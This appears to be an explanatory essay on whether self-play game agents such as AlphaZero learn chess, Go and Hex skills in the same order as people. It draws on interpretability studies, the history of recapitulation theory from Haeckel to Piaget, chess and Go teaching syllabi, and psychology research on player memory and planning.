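# Do self-play agents learn in the same order as people?

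## What does it mean to say that a self-play agent learns in the human order?

Self-play is a way of training a game-playing program, usually called an agent, against current or recent copies of itself. The agent starts with the rules of the game and plays random moves. Nobody shows it human games or tells it which moves are good. Researchers have used self-play to build programs that beat the strongest human players at chess and Go. Because they can save copies of an agent throughout its training, they can also check what it has learned and when. Three hours into its training, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went greedily after captures, much as a human beginner does. But it was late to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that people learn near the start.

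To say that an agent learns in "the human order" is to compare the order in which it learns things with the order in which people do. There are several human orders to compare against, and several ways to determine the agent's.

### The training loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and each tries to control more of the board than the opponent. Earlier versions of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, trained first on thousands of games between people, but AlphaGo Zero skipped this stage (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the full procedure.

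The agent's central component is a neural network, a large function with adjustable parameters, written θ. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability to each possible move. The value, v, predicts the result of the game for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Before training, the parameters are random, so both outputs are meaningless.

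The agent chooses each move by running a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations, rather than by simply playing the move that the policy rates highest. Each pass of the search, called a simulation, follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. At each step, the search takes the move with the largest sum Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already visited it. The search therefore starts with the moves that the policy rates highly and shifts towards those that lead to positions with higher average values. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, in about 0.4 seconds. The share of visits that each move received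 forms a second set of move probabilities, π.

These searched probabilities are usually much better than the policy's own. In a tournament after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero with search had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the raw network, which plays its most probable move without search, had 3,055. (A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about three games in four.) The network learns by imitating the search, and it improves because the search plays better than it does.

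When a game ends, the rules determine the winner. The agent stores every position from the game together with the search's probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² trains the value. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the term equals 0.64; if the player lost, it equals 1.44, and the correction is larger. The term −πᵀ log p trains the policy to copy the search. Suppose the search put 80% of its visits on one move and 20% on another, while the policy gave each 50%. The term is then about 0.69, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.50 when the policy also gives them 80% and 20%. The last term, c‖θ‖², depends only on the network's parameters and keeps them small, so that the network does not fit too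 closely to the games in its store.

The adjusted network plays new games, the search improves on its new policy, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and included 4.9 million games and 700,000 training steps, each of which updated the parameters once on a batch of 2,048 positions. Every 1,000 steps the system saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. A new checkpoint took over generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, the successor program for chess, shogi and Go, dropped this trial and used the latest network throughout. AlphaZero kept the same loss, with z = 0 for a draw.

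Any order in which the agent learns skills is a by-product of prediction and imitation. The formula has no terms for captures, ladders or openings, and the loop doesn't rank skills by difficulty.

### Three human orders

People who compare agents with humans tend to conflate three sequences. The first is the order in which individuals improve, such as what a player can do reliably after ten games, a hundred games or five years. The second is the order in which teachers present material, whether in a beginner's book or in the dedicated Go schools that, as Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play*, exist in China, Korea and Japan. The third is the order in which a community of players made discoveries over the centuries.

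The paper on AlphaGo Zero uses all of these senses of "human order" within a few pages. Silver and colleagues compare the agent's focus on capturing stones after three hours of training to that of a human beginner, which concerns how individuals learn. They call ladders one of the first elements of Go that humans learn, but people learn ladders early at least as much because of how teachers teach Go as because of how difficult ladders are. They close with a historical comparison between a few days of training and the knowledge that humankind gathered over thousands of years and distilled into proverbs and books.

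These sequences can differ greatly. The Berlin defence, a reply for Black in one of the oldest chess openings, was long considered slightly inferior until the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik championed it at the top level, so it comes late in the community's order. A student today can find it in an opening book in the first month, but may need years more to handle the endgames it leads to. An agent that took up the Berlin defence early would match when students can first read about it, but not when the chess community came to accept it.

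Each order also needs different evidence. Evidence for the order in which individuals improve comes from tests of players at different levels, evidence for the order of teaching comes from syllabuses and textbooks, and evidence for the order of discovery comes from dated game records. The old doctrine of recapitulation holds that an individual's development repeats a longer history. If it applied here, individuals would learn in the order in which the community made its discoveries, but that claim needs testing and cannot serve as a definition.

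### Dating a skill in an agent

The order in which an agent learns is also hard to establish. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) lists concepts that an agent called QZero learned from self-play alone, including life-and-death (whether a group of stones can be saved from capture), ko (a fight in which the players could retake the same point forever if the rules allowed it) and territory. The list shows that QZero learned these concepts, but not in what order. Putting them in order requires a date for each skill, and researchers have used at least four kinds of date.

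The simplest way to date when an agent learns something is by its first appearance in play. Silver and colleagues did this for five joseki, standard corner sequences from human Go, using AlphaGo Zero's training games. But a short sequence can appear in those games by accident. The agent played 25,000 games per iteration, chose the first 30 moves of each at random in proportion to the search's visit counts, and added noise so that any move might be tried. The paper therefore also gives a timeline of popularity, which shows rises and declines that a date of first appearance misses. At 47 hours the most frequent corner sequence was one common in professional play, and later the agent preferred a new variation.

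Reliable use is a stricter standard. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, applied it to Hex, a game in which two players fill cells until one of them has built an unbroken chain across the board. They took 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero-type agent and built 100 test positions for each of several patterns that Hex players teach to newcomers. For patterns that help a player connect, they arranged each position so that the agent would win if it used the pattern correctly and lose if it did not. The tests give a pass rate at every checkpoint, but researchers must still choose the rate that counts as having the skill. A threshold of 5% improvement over the starting level gives a much earlier date than convergence, which came near the end of training. For some skills, a high threshold would give no date at all. In a quarter of the relevant tests, for example,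 the agent was still playing into cells that could no longer affect the result when training ended.

Researchers can also look inside the network with a probe, a simple model trained to read a named concept from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its outputs. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for a wide range of chess concepts at every layer of the network and at many checkpoints. For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success by r², which is 1 when the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board input, to see what the network's own computation added, and on random numbers, which a sound probe should not be able to predict. They acknowledge that no clear threshold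 between 0 and 1 shows that a concept is present, and that a probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept.

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its play, so McGrath and colleagues also asked when each concept began to influence the network's value output. They fitted a formula that predicts this output from a handful of human concepts, and tracked the formula's weights over a million training steps. Material, roughly the total worth of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from about 32,000. The method finds correlations and does not intervene on the network, so it can't establish that these concepts influenced the value.

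These dates can differ for a single skill, such as counting pieces in chess. A probe can read how many pieces a player has throughout training, even before the first step, because the input already encodes where the pieces stand. Material has no noticeable weight in the agent's value estimate until about 16,000 steps. The relative worth of the different pieces approaches the conventional figures only after about 128,000 steps, an eighth of the run.

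In chess, information was readable in the network before the agent used it. Lovering and colleagues found the reverse in Hex, where the first improvements on the playing tests came before the first improvements in the probes. They favour the explanation that the tree search finds how to use a pattern, and the network learns it afterwards as training pushes the policy towards the search's choices. The agent with search began to pass their tests before the policy alone did, which fits this explanation. The two methods also measured different players, since playing tests with search measure the network and the search together, while probes measure only the network.

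Some pairs of skills may not develop in any order. The Hex agent's representation of which cells are adjacent improved at about the same time as the patterns that depend on it, and Lovering and colleagues concluded that simple and complex concepts develop in parallel, without an obvious curriculum. With 21 checkpoints, skills learned close together will first appear at the same checkpoint even if one came first.

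### Comparing the two lists

Suppose someone has chosen one human order and one way of dating the agent's skills, and has two clean lists. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), is a standard measure of how well the lists agree. It is the number of pairs of skills that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Because τ uses only the order, one list can be in years and the other in training steps.

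Here is an invented example with five Go skills. The agent follows the human order except that the second human skill comes last.

| Skill | Human order | Agent's order |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing a single stone | 1 | 1 |
| Playing out a ladder | 2 | 5 |
| Keeping a group alive | 3 | 2 |
| Fighting a ko | 4 | 3 |
| Counting a close endgame | 5 | 4 |

Five skills make ten pairs. The three pairs containing the ladder and a skill below it are reversed, and the other seven agree, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. This apparently moderate agreement is weak evidence of a shared order, because 29 of the 120 possible orders of five skills would score 0.4 or higher. A random shuffle would therefore do this well almost one time in four.

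Five of the seven agreements were inevitable, because some of the skills depend on others. A ladder is a way of capturing stones, so no player can use one reliably without being able to capture. Keeping a group alive means making it safe from capture, and a ko consists of captures. Counting the endgame requires knowing which groups are alive, and therefore what capture is. Any learner must therefore learn to capture before learning the other four skills, and learn to keep a group alive before learning to count. Of the five pairs that could have gone either way, two agree and three are reversed, which gives τ = −0.2. An agent that chose at random among all the orders these prerequisites allow would average about 0.57 across all ten pairs, higher than the 0.4 that looked like moderate agreement.

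Only the free pairs, whose order isn't fixed by prerequisites, are evidence of whether the agent and humans learn alike. Which pairs are free depends on how we date the learning of a concept. An agent needs a concept's prerequisites before it can use the concept reliably, but a ladder can appear on the board by luck before the agent captures anything on purpose, and a probe can detect a concept before it detects that concept's prerequisites.

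Some concepts depend on others for practical rather than logical reasons. McGrath and colleagues think it plausible that a basic grasp of what the pieces are worth should come before the discovery that mobile pieces are better. A player could in principle learn these in the opposite order, but mobility may bring little advantage to a player who keeps giving pieces away. If the game leads every learner through that sequence, then finding it in both AlphaZero and people is little evidence that they learn alike. When McGrath and colleagues ran their probes on a second AlphaZero, trained from scratch, the concepts developed in much the same way, so the sequence was probably not an accident of one run. However, both runs used the same algorithm, so the comparison cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the game's.

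## Where does the idea that learners repeat history come from?

The idea began as a claim about embryos. In 1808 the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Meckel argued that an embryo passes through the adult forms of simpler animals before reaching its own. On this view, a human embryo resembles a fish at one stage. Educators and psychologists later applied the idea to children's minds and gave new reasons why an individual's development should match a longer history. Some of those reasons cannot apply to a self-play agent because it has no ancestors.

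### Embryos and ancestors

In 1828 Karl Ernst von Baer, an embryologist at Königsberg, argued against Meckel with four rules. The general features of a large group of animals appear in the embryo before the special ones. Less general features then develop from the more general, until the most specialised appear. The embryo of one kind of animal moves steadily away from the forms of other kinds rather than passing through them. The embryo of a higher animal therefore resembles only the embryo of a lower one, never the adult. A chick embryo, for example, is recognisably a vertebrate before it is recognisably a bird, but it never resembles an adult fish.

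The zoologist Ernst Haeckel revived recapitulation in 1866 and gave it an evolutionary form, the biogenetic law. According to this law, ontogeny (the development of an individual) is a short, rapid repetition of phylogeny (the evolutionary history of its ancestors). Haeckel saw the slits in a human embryo's neck as the gill slits of an adult fish ancestor, whereas under von Baer's rules they are a feature that fish and human embryos share before their development diverges.

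Stephen Jay Gould's history of the subject, *Ontogeny and Phylogeny* (1977), identifies two assumptions that the law needs. New features must arise at the end of development, so that the old adult form becomes a stage on the way to the new one. Earlier stages must also become shorter, because otherwise development would grow longer with every addition. If an ancestor develops through stages A, B and C, its descendant goes through A, B, C and D, with the first three compressed. Haeckel believed, as many biologists then did, that parents could pass on features they had acquired during their lives. This explained why new stages came last, since adults acquired the new features after they had finished developing.

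Many embryos didn't fit Haeckel's law. He called the features that matched ancestral adults palingenetic, and treated the others, such as the yolk, as later adaptations that had obscured the record. With these two categories he could explain away almost any exception. Gould argues that it took more than exceptions to defeat the law. Experimental embryologists lost interest in ancestry and turned to the immediate physical causes of development. Genetics then showed that parents do not pass on acquired features in the way Haeckel's mechanism required, and that a mutation can change any stage of development, not only the last. Evolution can even reverse the pattern. The axolotl, a salamander, keeps its larval gills as an adult, so the adult resembles the young of its ancestors.

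Von Baer's rules have lasted better as a rough description, and they don't require development to repeat history. Applied to games, they would suggest that two learners share general knowledge early on and then diverge as each specialises. Their early stages could look alike even if neither was repeating the other's development.

### The child as history

Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher, applied the parallel to schooling in *Education* (1861), five years before Haeckel published his law. He held that children should acquire knowledge in the order in which humankind had acquired it, and gave two reasons that later writers often conflated. The first was that children inherit an aptitude for learning things in the ancestral order. The second, which doesn't depend on his biology, was that people had reached their knowledge of each subject by a particular route, and that the relation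 between minds and the world probably allowed no other. Since each child faces the same world with the same kind of mind, Spencer reasoned, the child must take the same route.

G. Stanley Hall, a leading American psychologist, relied on the biology. He founded the first psychology research laboratory in the United States, according to *Hall’s developmental theory and Haeckel’s recapitulationism* (2015). *The Child as History* (2012), an essay from SERC, a science-education centre at Carleton College, describes how he traced childhood fears to problems that adult ancestors had faced. In 1909 Hall opened a Children's Institute at Clark University, partly to collect data that would confirm the theory. New World Encyclopedia's *G. Stanley Hall* calls the results disappointing.

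Meanwhile, educators built the culture-epoch curriculum on the parallel. In Germany, Tuiskon Ziller started pupils on folk tales and *Robinson Crusoe*, then took them through biblical history to the Reformation. The American philosopher John Dewey (1916) criticised the doctrine in *Education as Conservative and Progressive*. As he described it, young children are in the mental and moral condition of "savagery", so teachers should give them the myths and songs that people produced at that stage. The children then move on to a pastoral stage, and so on up to the present. Dewey replied that strict repetition would have made evolution impossible, because each generation would only have relived the last. He argued that development had advanced by taking shortcuts, and that education should help children take them.

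The curriculum also made the theory behind it harder to test, because pupils who are taught a subject in historical order will learn it in that order, whatever their inherited tendencies.

### Piaget and García's mechanics

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied how children come to understand number, space and cause, and used the results to ask how knowledge in general grows. He called this genetic epistemology, where "genetic" refers to origins, not genes. Piaget's *Genetic Psychology and Epistemology* (1953) describes child psychology as "a kind of mental embryology". The phrase recalls Haeckel, and Tsou (2006), in *Genetic Epistemology and Piaget's Philosophy of Science*, thinks that recapitulation is probably the source of Piaget's hypothesis that children's understanding and knowledge in general grow in parallel. But Tsou adds that the parallel is in how knowledge moves from one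 level to the next, not in what people know at each level.

Piaget's fullest treatment of the idea is *Psychogenesis and the History of Science* (*Psicogénesis e historia de la ciencia*; Piaget and García, 1982), which he finished with the physicist Rolando García shortly before his death. Piaget and García compare children's thinking with the history of mechanics, geometry and algebra. Their closest match is with the physics of motion before Newton.

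The historical problem was why a stone keeps moving after it leaves the hand. Piaget's team rolled a marble into a row of others and asked the children why the last marble shot off while the ones in the middle stayed where they were.

| Step | Physics before Newton | Children explaining the marbles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aristotle: a moving body needs an inner mover as well as an outer one | The last marble leaves by itself |
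| 2 | An outer force is enough, with no inner mover | Each marble moves and pushes the next |
| 3 | Buridan: the force gives the body an impetus, which carries it along | An impulse passes through the marbles (about 7 or 8 years) |
| 4 | Impetus results from motion and comes close to acceleration | The impulse comes from increasing speed (about 11 or 12 years) |

Children at the second step were so sure of their account that they believed they had seen the middle marbles move. When a wooden block replaced the row, they pressed down on it to keep it still and said they had felt it shift. A child of seven years and eight months, at the third step, said that the force enters the heart of each marble in turn. Some children also came close to Aristotle's doctrine that each thing returns to its proper place. One eight-year-old volunteered that a rolling marble must have "its natural place".

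Piaget and García reject a Haeckel-style explanation for three reasons. Nobody has ever found a case of people inheriting ideas biologically. The Genevan and Polish children in the studies did not descend from Aristotle or Buridan. And every adult in history was a child first, so childhood thinking came before Aristotle's physics and cannot be a replay of it. They argue instead that theorists and children both start from the experience of pushing, throwing and moving their bodies. Each step reorganises what the previous step achieved and makes the next one possible.

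Children cover in a few years what took physicists many centuries. Piaget and García attribute this speed to the adults around children, who constantly give them new problems, but maintain that each child still has to construct the means of solving those problems.

### From objects to structures

Piaget and García would find it absurd to look for such a match in content in the history of physics from Newton to quantum mechanics, because children have no counterpart to those theories. For the mature sciences they claim only that the transitions between stages work in similar ways. The main transition has three steps, which they call *intra*, *inter* and *trans*. Thinkers at the *intra* step analyse objects one at a time. At the *inter* step they study relations and transformations between objects, and at the *trans* step they build structures that explain the transformations.

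The history of geometry is an example. Euclid and his successors studied the properties of particular figures, such as the angles of a triangle. In 1822 Jean-Victor Poncelet published a treatise on the properties that figures keep under projection. A circle's shadow on a tilted screen can be an ellipse, so projection can change lengths and angles, but straight lines still cast straight shadows. Fifty years later Felix Klein defined a geometry by a group of transformations. A group is a collection that also contains the result of carrying out any two of its transformations in turn, or of undoing any one. Euclidean geometry studies the properties that stay the same under rotations, reflections and shifts, including lengths. Projective geometry allows more transformations, so fewer properties stay the same. Klein's definition let mathematicians treat both geometries as cases of a single structure.

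Each transition needed new tools. Analytic geometry and calculus prepared the way for projective geometry, and group theory prepared the way for Klein's work. Piaget and García think the stages must come in this order, because people have to identify things before they can study the relations between them, and have to find transformations before they can organise them.

They report the same three steps in tasks with no obvious historical counterpart. In one, researchers asked children to find every possible path between two points. The youngest invented one path at a time, each a slight variation on the last. At seven or eight, children could anticipate a range of related paths, such as straight, curved and zigzag ones. By eleven or twelve, they recognised that there were infinitely many and could give a rule for generating more.

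The geometry case also shows how far this claim is from recapitulation. According to Piaget, children begin with topological intuitions, such as whether one thing is inside another, then develop projective notions, and later construct abstract systems of reference for locating things. Mathematicians studied measured figures in antiquity, developed projective geometry mainly in the nineteenth century, and established topology later still. Kendall's τ between the two orders is −1, a complete reversal. Piaget and García can accept this because they compare the transitions, not the topics. But this makes their claim much harder to refute, because the dates when topics were developed can't count against it.

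### Objections and replies

Philosophers of science had long separated how someone reaches an idea from what justifies it. Hans Reichenbach assigned discovery to psychology and history, and only justification to philosophy. On this view, a child's first ideas about space have no bearing on whether geometry is justified. Piaget and García answer that early knowledge remains part of later knowledge, because each stage reorganises what came before. Their example is the idea of a rigid body. Until the nineteenth century, geometers thought people simply perceived rigidity, but in an experiment with children, perception was not enough to give them the idea. Researchers slid a triangle of rigid rods slowly across a page and asked the children to draw the path of each corner. The youngest did not preserve the arrangement of the corners, even at the end of the movement. Older children preserved it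 at the end but not along the way, although they had watched the triangle throughout. Children only later reasoned that the distances between the corners could not change.

Historians have a different objection. Since Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), many have tried to understand past theories on their own terms rather than as steps towards present ones. Anyone who divides two thousand years of physics into four periods with the children's four stages in mind has a good chance of finding a match, and Piaget and García concede that their choice of historical material is somewhat arbitrary. Their account of mechanics also fits badly with their general theory, which holds that each advance in knowledge incorporates what it replaces. They write that nothing in Aristotle's science of motion was worth saving, and that seventeenth-century mechanics swept away the earlier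 ideas. They could answer that later physicists kept the experience of pushing and throwing and discarded only the doctrine, but that would reconcile the case with the theory only by using "incorporates" very loosely.

Mathematics educators have objected both to teaching in historical order and to Piaget's picture of the child. In 1962 a group of at least 65 North American mathematicians endorsed a "genetic principle" that pupils should broadly retrace the subject's development. Edward Begle, who led a major reform of American school mathematics, replied that pupils would then have to calculate with Egyptian, Babylonian, Greek and Roman numerals before they met the decimal system. His example shows that a beginner can learn something early even if a community discovered it late. The objection doesn't apply to Piaget and García's version, because they don't recommend following the historical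 order.

A more serious difficulty is that children have teachers. *How children, under instruction, develop mathematical understanding*, a chapter influenced by the mathematician Hans Freudenthal, argues that children acquire all but the most basic mathematics through instruction and other social interaction. If so, the regular stages that Piaget observed may partly reflect what adults teach and when.

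Piaget and García can point to skills that children develop without lessons. Researchers gave children a set of rods and asked what makes a rod bend. One nine-year-old tested thickness by comparing a long, thin rod with a short, thick one. He or she preferred this to a fairer comparison because the rods were "more different". From eleven or twelve, children changed one factor at a time and kept the others equal, although nobody had taught them experimental method. But these children had grown up in a culture full of measurement and explanation. Even *élan*, their word for the marbles' impulse, was an adult word, though Piaget and García argue that the children gave it a meaning of their own. Studies of children cannot fully separate what children work out themselves from what they pick up from their culture, because no child grows up without adults.

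### Three reasons for two sequences to agree

When an individual learns a subject in the same order as a community did, the individual may have inherited that order, the subject may have to be learned in that order, or both may have learned by the same mechanism. Self-play agents help distinguish these explanations because they have no human ancestors and no teacher, and they learn differently from us in known ways.

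Inheritance can be biological, as Haeckel and Hall believed, or cultural, as when a syllabus preserves the order of discovery. An agent that starts from random parameters and never sees a human game has neither kind. If inheritance were the whole explanation, the agent's order would match the human one only where one skill is a prerequisite for another. Only further agreement would count against that explanation.

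Spencer's second argument is that the subject itself may lead every learner to acquire knowledge in the same order, because some knowledge may be useless until the learner has other knowledge. McGrath and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether chess has a natural progression of knowledge. If it does, an agent should follow the human order wherever the game fixes it. That order should stay mostly the same under a different learning algorithm but change if the rules change. There would be no reason to expect agreement on matters that the game leaves open, such as which of two equally good openings is learned first.

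If the match between individuals and communities comes instead from a mechanism that people share, an agent that learns by imitating its own tree search should depart from the human order wherever its learning differs from ours. Researchers could test this by keeping the game fixed and changing the amount of search or the loss function. However, the prediction depends on how broadly we define the mechanism. In Piaget and García's very general account, learners fit new experience into the structures they already have and adjust those structures when it doesn't fit. A neural network that corrects its errors might count as doing this. If so, Piaget and García would expect the agent to progress as people do, from single objects to relations to structures, even if it learned particular skills in a different order.

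AlphaZero's value output reflected material before threats and mobility. Material can be counted piece by piece, whereas threats and mobility depend on how pieces stand in relation to one another and to the board, so the order fits a move from *intra* to *inter*. It fits an order imposed by chess equally well, which makes these explanations hard to separate. A better test would use two skills that are equally useful and equally easy to learn in either order, but that people nearly always learn in the same order. If an agent with no teacher repeatedly learned them in the human order too, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism. If its order varied from run to run, the human pattern would more likely come from teaching or some specifically human way of learning.

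## In what order do people learn chess and Go, and how is that known?

That test needs pairs of skills that people reliably learn in a known order. Chess and Go both have long teaching traditions, so it is easy to find out what teachers teach first, but harder to find out what pupils learn first. Psychologists have measured how players of different strengths remember positions and plan ahead, but these experiments seldom show when a player learned a particular skill, which researchers can work out for an agent from its checkpoints.

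### The chess syllabus

Chess courses for beginners usually start with how the pieces move and what they are worth. By convention, a pawn counts 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Pupils then learn tactics, which are short sequences that win material or force checkmate. Later they learn positional play, which means gradually improving where their pieces and pawns stand.

Many children, for example, learn chess through the Steps Method, which Rob Brunia and Cor van Wijgerden developed in 1987. According to *The Steps Method for learning and teaching chess*, it is the official method of the Dutch chess federation. Schools and clubs in Belgium, Germany, Switzerland and Austria use it too. The first of its six steps covers the rules and basic skills. New In Chess' *Manual for Chess Trainers Step 2* lists the lessons that follow. After a lesson on active pieces, pupils spend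 two on double attacks (or forks) by the queen, in which she attacks two targets at once. They then learn the pin, which stops a piece from moving because a more valuable one stands behind it. After that, they learn to remove a defender, follow three "golden rules" and find checkmate in two moves. Later lessons cover forks by the knight, checkmate with a rook and discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of another's way.

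The manual puts tactics first on the grounds that they decide all games at this level and that even the simplest positional concepts are too hard to teach as a subject. It recommends that trainers introduce positional concepts by pointing them out in the children's own games. According to the manual, tactical chances grow out of good positional play in strong players' games but "come out of thin air" in beginners' games. If that is right, beginners can use tactics without positional skill, and the order reflects a judgement about what is useful and teachable rather than a matter of prerequisites.

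Students meet positional play gradually. Van Wijgerden's *Stufe 3*, the third workbook, includes an exercise on pawn structure among others on trapping pieces and exploiting pins. The Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge's *Step 3 Extra* (2020), a guide to a companion workbook, still describes an almost exclusive focus on tactics and checkmating patterns, which it presents as the most essential skills to build early. Van Wijgerden's *Handbuch für Schachtrainer Stufe 5*, for the fifth step, covers open files, queen endings and zugzwang (having to move when every move does harm).

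Susan Polgar's beginners' book, *A World Champion's Guide to Chess* (Russell Enterprises), uses a different order from the Steps Method. After the rules, it spends 37 pages on checkmate in one move, then nine on capturing pieces, and then covers forks, pins and discovered attacks. The two orders differ less than they seem to, because a pupil who can find checkmate in two moves must already recognise checkmate in one. Both courses probably teach the simplest checkmates before forks.

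Both also introduce forks before pins, and pins before discovered attacks. None of these tactics is a prerequisite for the others, so any two of them form a free pair. But this is agreement between teachers about teaching order, and it depends on how finely we divide the skills. The Steps Method, for example, teaches queen forks before pins and knight forks after them.

### The Go syllabus

Go teachers usually begin with capture. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty, which is an empty point next to it. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. Pupils learn to notice when a group has one liberty left, and then how to catch a group that the opponent is trying to save. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the group with one liberty after every move. In a net, the attacker plays a little further away and blocks every exit at once.

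Pupils next learn the rule of two eyes. If a group surrounds two separate empty points, the opponent can never capture it, because they cannot fill both at once. This rule lets pupils judge which groups will survive. They usually learn opening strategy and accurate endgame counting later, since both depend on that judgement.

Go teachers differ most over the first few lessons. Some start with a simplified game in which the first player to capture a stone wins. Others start with the full rules on a 9-by-9 board, so pupils have to count territory at least roughly at the end of their first game. A beginner may therefore start counting before or after learning ladders. Accurate counting in a close endgame is a different skill and comes late in either case.

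Silver and colleagues' remark about ladders rests on this tradition, and they offer no measurements of learners to support it. The order of lessons shows when pupils first meet ladders, but not when they can reliably read one across a crowded board.

### Remembering positions

The best-known measurements of chess skill concern memory. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur in the American rating system) and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. The positions came from games between advanced players, and the middlegame positions had 24 to 26 pieces.

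On the first attempt at these middlegame positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. In endgame positions, which had 12 to 15 pieces, the averages were about eight, seven and four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, so it didn't come simply from a better memory. All three players did worse with the random positions than the beginner had done with real ones. Chase and Simon concluded that experienced players store familiar groups of pieces as single units, which they called chunks.

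To find the chunks, they timed how long the players paused between placing pieces. Pieces placed less than two seconds apart tended to be related, for example by defending each other or forming a row of pawns. After longer pauses, the next piece was related to the last one only slightly more often than by chance.

Three players are a very small sample, but the main results have held up. Gobet and Simon's *Expert Chess Memory* (1998) again found that the two-second boundary works, although its masters used much larger chunks than the 1973 master. Gobet and Simon had corrected the result for random positions in 1996, when they pooled earlier experiments and found that experts do have a slight advantage on random boards (described in the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*). A few familiar groups of pieces still occur on these boards by chance, and experts can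 use them.

Chase and Simon's experiment is good evidence that players accumulate patterns, but it doesn't show that they learn small patterns before large ones, or in any other particular order. Chase and Simon also compared the kinds of relation that linked each player's successive pieces, such as defence, attack, closeness and shared colour. In the memory task, the correlations between the players ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. The beginner and the master grouped pieces in much the same ways, although the master remembered far more.

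### Planning further ahead

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters look no further ahead than weaker players. Chase and Simon concluded from this finding that masters are better mainly because they see good moves at once. Later researchers have disputed this, partly because chess is so complicated that a player's plans are hard to infer from the moves.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game than chess or Go. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search completely.

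The researchers fitted a model of human thinking to each participant's moves. The model scores a position with a weighted sum:

V(s) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s)

Here fᵢ(s) counts how often a feature appears in position s, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and wᵢ is the importance the player gives it. The model then searches ahead from the most promising moves, omitting features at random to imitate lapses of attention. Fitting the model to a player gives three measurements: how many moves ahead the player plans, how often the player overlooks a feature, and how well the player's scores agree with the true value of positions (called heuristic quality).

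Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, and by the last they had gained about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of these points to fewer lapses of attention and 36 to deeper planning. Heuristic quality fell slightly, which lowered the gain by about 7 points. About 15 points of the gain remain unexplained by these three factors. Planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. The participants also played faster in later sessions, so extra thinking time does not explain the deeper planning.

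The researchers repeated the analysis on 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Planning and attention improved again, and this time heuristic quality did too. The app users had started with a heuristic quality of 0.48, compared with 0.53 for the laboratory participants, so they had more to learn about which features mattered. The laboratory participants did not have long experience of the game either, but Van Opheusden and colleagues think they arrived with roughly correct ideas about what to look for, whereas a self-play agent's first evaluations are random.

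These results don't rule out Chase and Simon's account. In a further experiment, experts were better at remembering the features that the model uses to score positions. Recognising those features faster would let a player examine more positions in the same time, and so plan further. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, describes the game as relatively simple, which limits what we can conclude about chess from the study. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect chess and Go players to depend more on learned features, many of which take long experience or explicit teaching to acquire.

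The study is especially useful for examining learning order because it followed the same people as they improved at a game with no established syllabus. But it measured three broad abilities, which all improved together in the app data, so it can't show whether players learned to block a row before they learned to threaten two rows at once.

### Move choice at different ratings

Chess websites have far larger samples. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the moves people make, using 169 million games from the website Lichess. The network receives the position and both players' ratings, so researchers can keep the position fixed, change a rating and see how the predicted move changes. It picks the move the human played in about 53% of positions, averaged across three broad skill groups.

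Most predicted moves don't depend on the player's strength. Even a large change in the player's rating changed the predicted move in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%. Much of the difference between weak and strong players therefore lies in a minority of positions.

Tang and colleagues looked for two patterns in 100,000 positions evaluated by the chess engine Stockfish. In 27% of them, the network's predicted probability of the correct move rose at every step up the rating scale. In about 22%, the network predicted a worse move for all ratings up to some level and the best move for all ratings above it. Tang and colleagues used these positions to test how coherent the network is, and did not sort them by skill. If researchers labelled each position in the second group with the skill it requires, they could find the rating at which players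 typically begin to get forks, pins or pawn endings right, which could provide a learning order.

The percentages also depend on the model. An earlier version of Maia used a separate network for each rating band, and its probability of the correct move rose steadily in only 1% of positions. Tang and colleagues consider Maia-2's smoother results more realistic, partly because, in their experience, players don't change erratically as they improve. But they designed Maia-2 to encourage smoothness without forcing it, so some of the steady improvement may come from the design rather than the players.

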